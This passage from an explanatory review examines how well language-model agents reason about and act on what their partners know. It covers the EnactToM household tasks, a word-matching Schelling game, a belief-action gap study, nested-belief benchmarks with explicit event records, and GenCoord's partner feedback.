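The two scores also measure different things at different times. To solve a task, the agents must meet every physical condition before time runs out. They answer the questions at the end, after reading all the messages. In the episode with the picture frame, Carol could have correctly answered a question about Alice's belief about cabinet 43, but she learned of that belief only on turn 16. To show that an agent failed to use a belief, researchers would have to ask about it when the agent chose its action.

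The revealed-secrets check, in which agents know each other's secrets, gives firmer support for a narrower conclusion. The house, the objects and the required actions stay the same. If agents can solve a task when everyone has all the facts but usually fail when the facts are divided, the difficulty probably lies in getting the right fact to the right partner in time. However, passing the check shows only that the agents used for it can solve the task with full information. Weaker models may struggle even then, so a fair comparison would run all seven models on the same 40 tasks, with and without the secrets revealed.

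Juneja and colleagues also relaxed the rule against instructions in the secrets and let them include whom to ask and whom to tell. The average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. They report that in early trials, agents with such instructions passed almost every task. Choosing what to tell whom therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. In this experiment, the task's author made that choice in advance, and the agents received no record of each other's beliefs. A list of which partner holds which fact and who can message whom might help as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

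### Choosing the same word without talking

EnactToM mixes reasoning about partners with searching, carrying and budgeting messages. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) removes the other tasks. In its game, two copies of the same model each choose one word from a list of four, and they win only if they choose the same one. They can't communicate, so they need a Schelling point, an option each player picks because it stands out as the one the other will pick.

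Each player has a profession. A tailor and a surgeon might see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", in random order. Rocca and colleagues vary what the players know about each other, which changes the best choice:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions. |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can allow for that. |
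| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It does not depend on either profession. |

Each agent's prompt includes a full description of what its partner knows. For example, when only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor's prompt states that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's profession but does know that the tailor knows the surgeon's. The tailor therefore has a correct description of the surgeon's first-order and second-order beliefs, and only has to use it.

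Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions, with three versions of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. They usually failed because the player with more information chose its own word or the shared one, as if its partner had that information too. When neither player knew, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. With that prompt, most other models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games.

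Two players choosing at random would match on some word in 25% of games and on the expected word in about 6%. The weaker models therefore weren't choosing at random, but knowing about their partner helped them much less than it should have. In many failed games, the written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but they still chose different words. This resembles the earlier games in which a model saw its opponent's next move in the prompt and still failed to play the winning reply.

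The game has some weaknesses as a test. Each model played only ten games under each combination of knowledge and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the professions and words, which may suit its own associations, and graded the models' reasoning. The expected word isn't always the only sensible one. If neither player knows the other's profession, both might pick "stitches" because it is the only word related to two of the others. They would win by the rules in their prompts, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental. The researchers have not yet tested people, so it is unclear how often human pairs would choose the expected words.

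Household agents would rarely face this problem, because they could settle it with one message. The result matters more once an agent has learned from a message or a written record what its partner knows. Having that information in the prompt was not enough for most of these models to act on it, though it usually was for the strongest one.

### Failing to use facts of any kind

An agent that ignores what its partner knows may have trouble acting on information in general. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied this problem in an agent with no partner. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and walk to a goal in a small grid, and it could see the whole grid at every step.

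They trained probes to read the agent's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and estimated how much it values each situation from the moves it makes. They then measured how much worse its chosen action a was than the best action under those beliefs:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here s is a possible situation, T(s, a) is the situation that follows from action a, g is that situation's estimated value, and E averages over the decoded beliefs. R is zero when the agent takes the best action according to those beliefs. R averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first, so reasoning seemed to make its actions more consistent with its beliefs.

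However, the estimates of value predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25% right. Three individual failures that Okcu and colleagues describe are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen path, then walked into the wall anyway. If an agent can ignore a wall it has just described, its failure to use a fact about a partner need not come from a special difficulty in reasoning about other minds.

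Some models may also do no better when asked directly what to do. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a benchmark of cooperative games that includes joint-planning questions about the same decisions agents face during play. Models that played badly also answered these questions badly. A question about what Alice believes covers only part of Bob's decision, so Bob can answer it correctly without having worked out what to do. Some of the apparent gap between knowing and acting may therefore arise because the belief questions are easier than the decisions.

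*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that take in images as well as text, with 200 trials each. Instructing the models to reason about their partners at a given order of theory of mind produced no consistent change in behaviour. Most models failed to send coherent nonverbal signals, and when they did send them, their partners failed to read and act on them. A better model of the partner would not be enough to fix both problems.

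### Newer models and written records

The models tested in EnactToM are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newer systems, but only on questions about stories. They first noticed that many questions with several nested beliefs are easier than they look. If Amy, Ben and Carol all watch someone move a cake and know that the others are watching, then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?". In an older benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four nested beliefs depended on four different events.

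You et al. wrote stories in which each layer of belief depends on a different event. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer directly, it was right 92.0% of the time about what one character believes, 62.0% about what one character thinks another believes, and 32.5% with four characters in the chain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%, 33.0% and 16.0%. In a small pilot, people got 33.3% right across all depths of belief, but they could not reread the stories.

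The one-character question is like Bob working out where Alice thinks the apple is, and the two-character question is like Bob working out what Alice thinks he believes. GPT-6 Sol handles one-character questions well, and Bob needs that kind of reasoning most often. Its scores might also be higher in an ordinary house, because the stories are deliberately tricky.

They then tried an explicit record. A language model reads the story once and lists each event, along with who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer to each question. This table compares the record with asking GPT-6 Sol to think step by step:

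| Characters in the chain | Step by step | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 58% | 70% |
| 3 | 52% | 67% |
| 4 | 42% | 76% |
| 5 | 44% | 90% |

With 100 questions at each depth, the five-point loss in the first row may be chance, but the gains at greater depths are too large to be. The record also raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score with a single character from 76% to 94%. An explicit record is therefore most useful when the beliefs are deeply nested or the model is weaker. A strong model that only needs to know where its partner thinks an object is may gain nothing from one, at least when the whole story is in its prompt. These questions don't test whether the model would act on its answers.

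Another approach is to let the partner correct a bad request. In *GenCoord* (2026), two agents in Minecraft must fill an order for a crafting table. One agent sees the order, and the other sees which of them has to do the crafting. Each proposes work based on its own information, and the system turns requests into commitments that the agents can carry out. If a request conflicts with what the partner privately knows, structured feedback lets the agent that made it change who does the work and how they hand it over. On task types held out for testing, agents succeeded 91.3% of the time, and 98.1% when a commitment could cover several steps.

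These tasks are probably much easier than EnactToM's, so the scores aren't comparable. Feedback from a partner can replace a guess about what that partner knows, but the method would have helped with the picture frame only if Carol had known that cabinet 40 was wrong. Bob sent his request to Carol, and only Alice could have corrected it.
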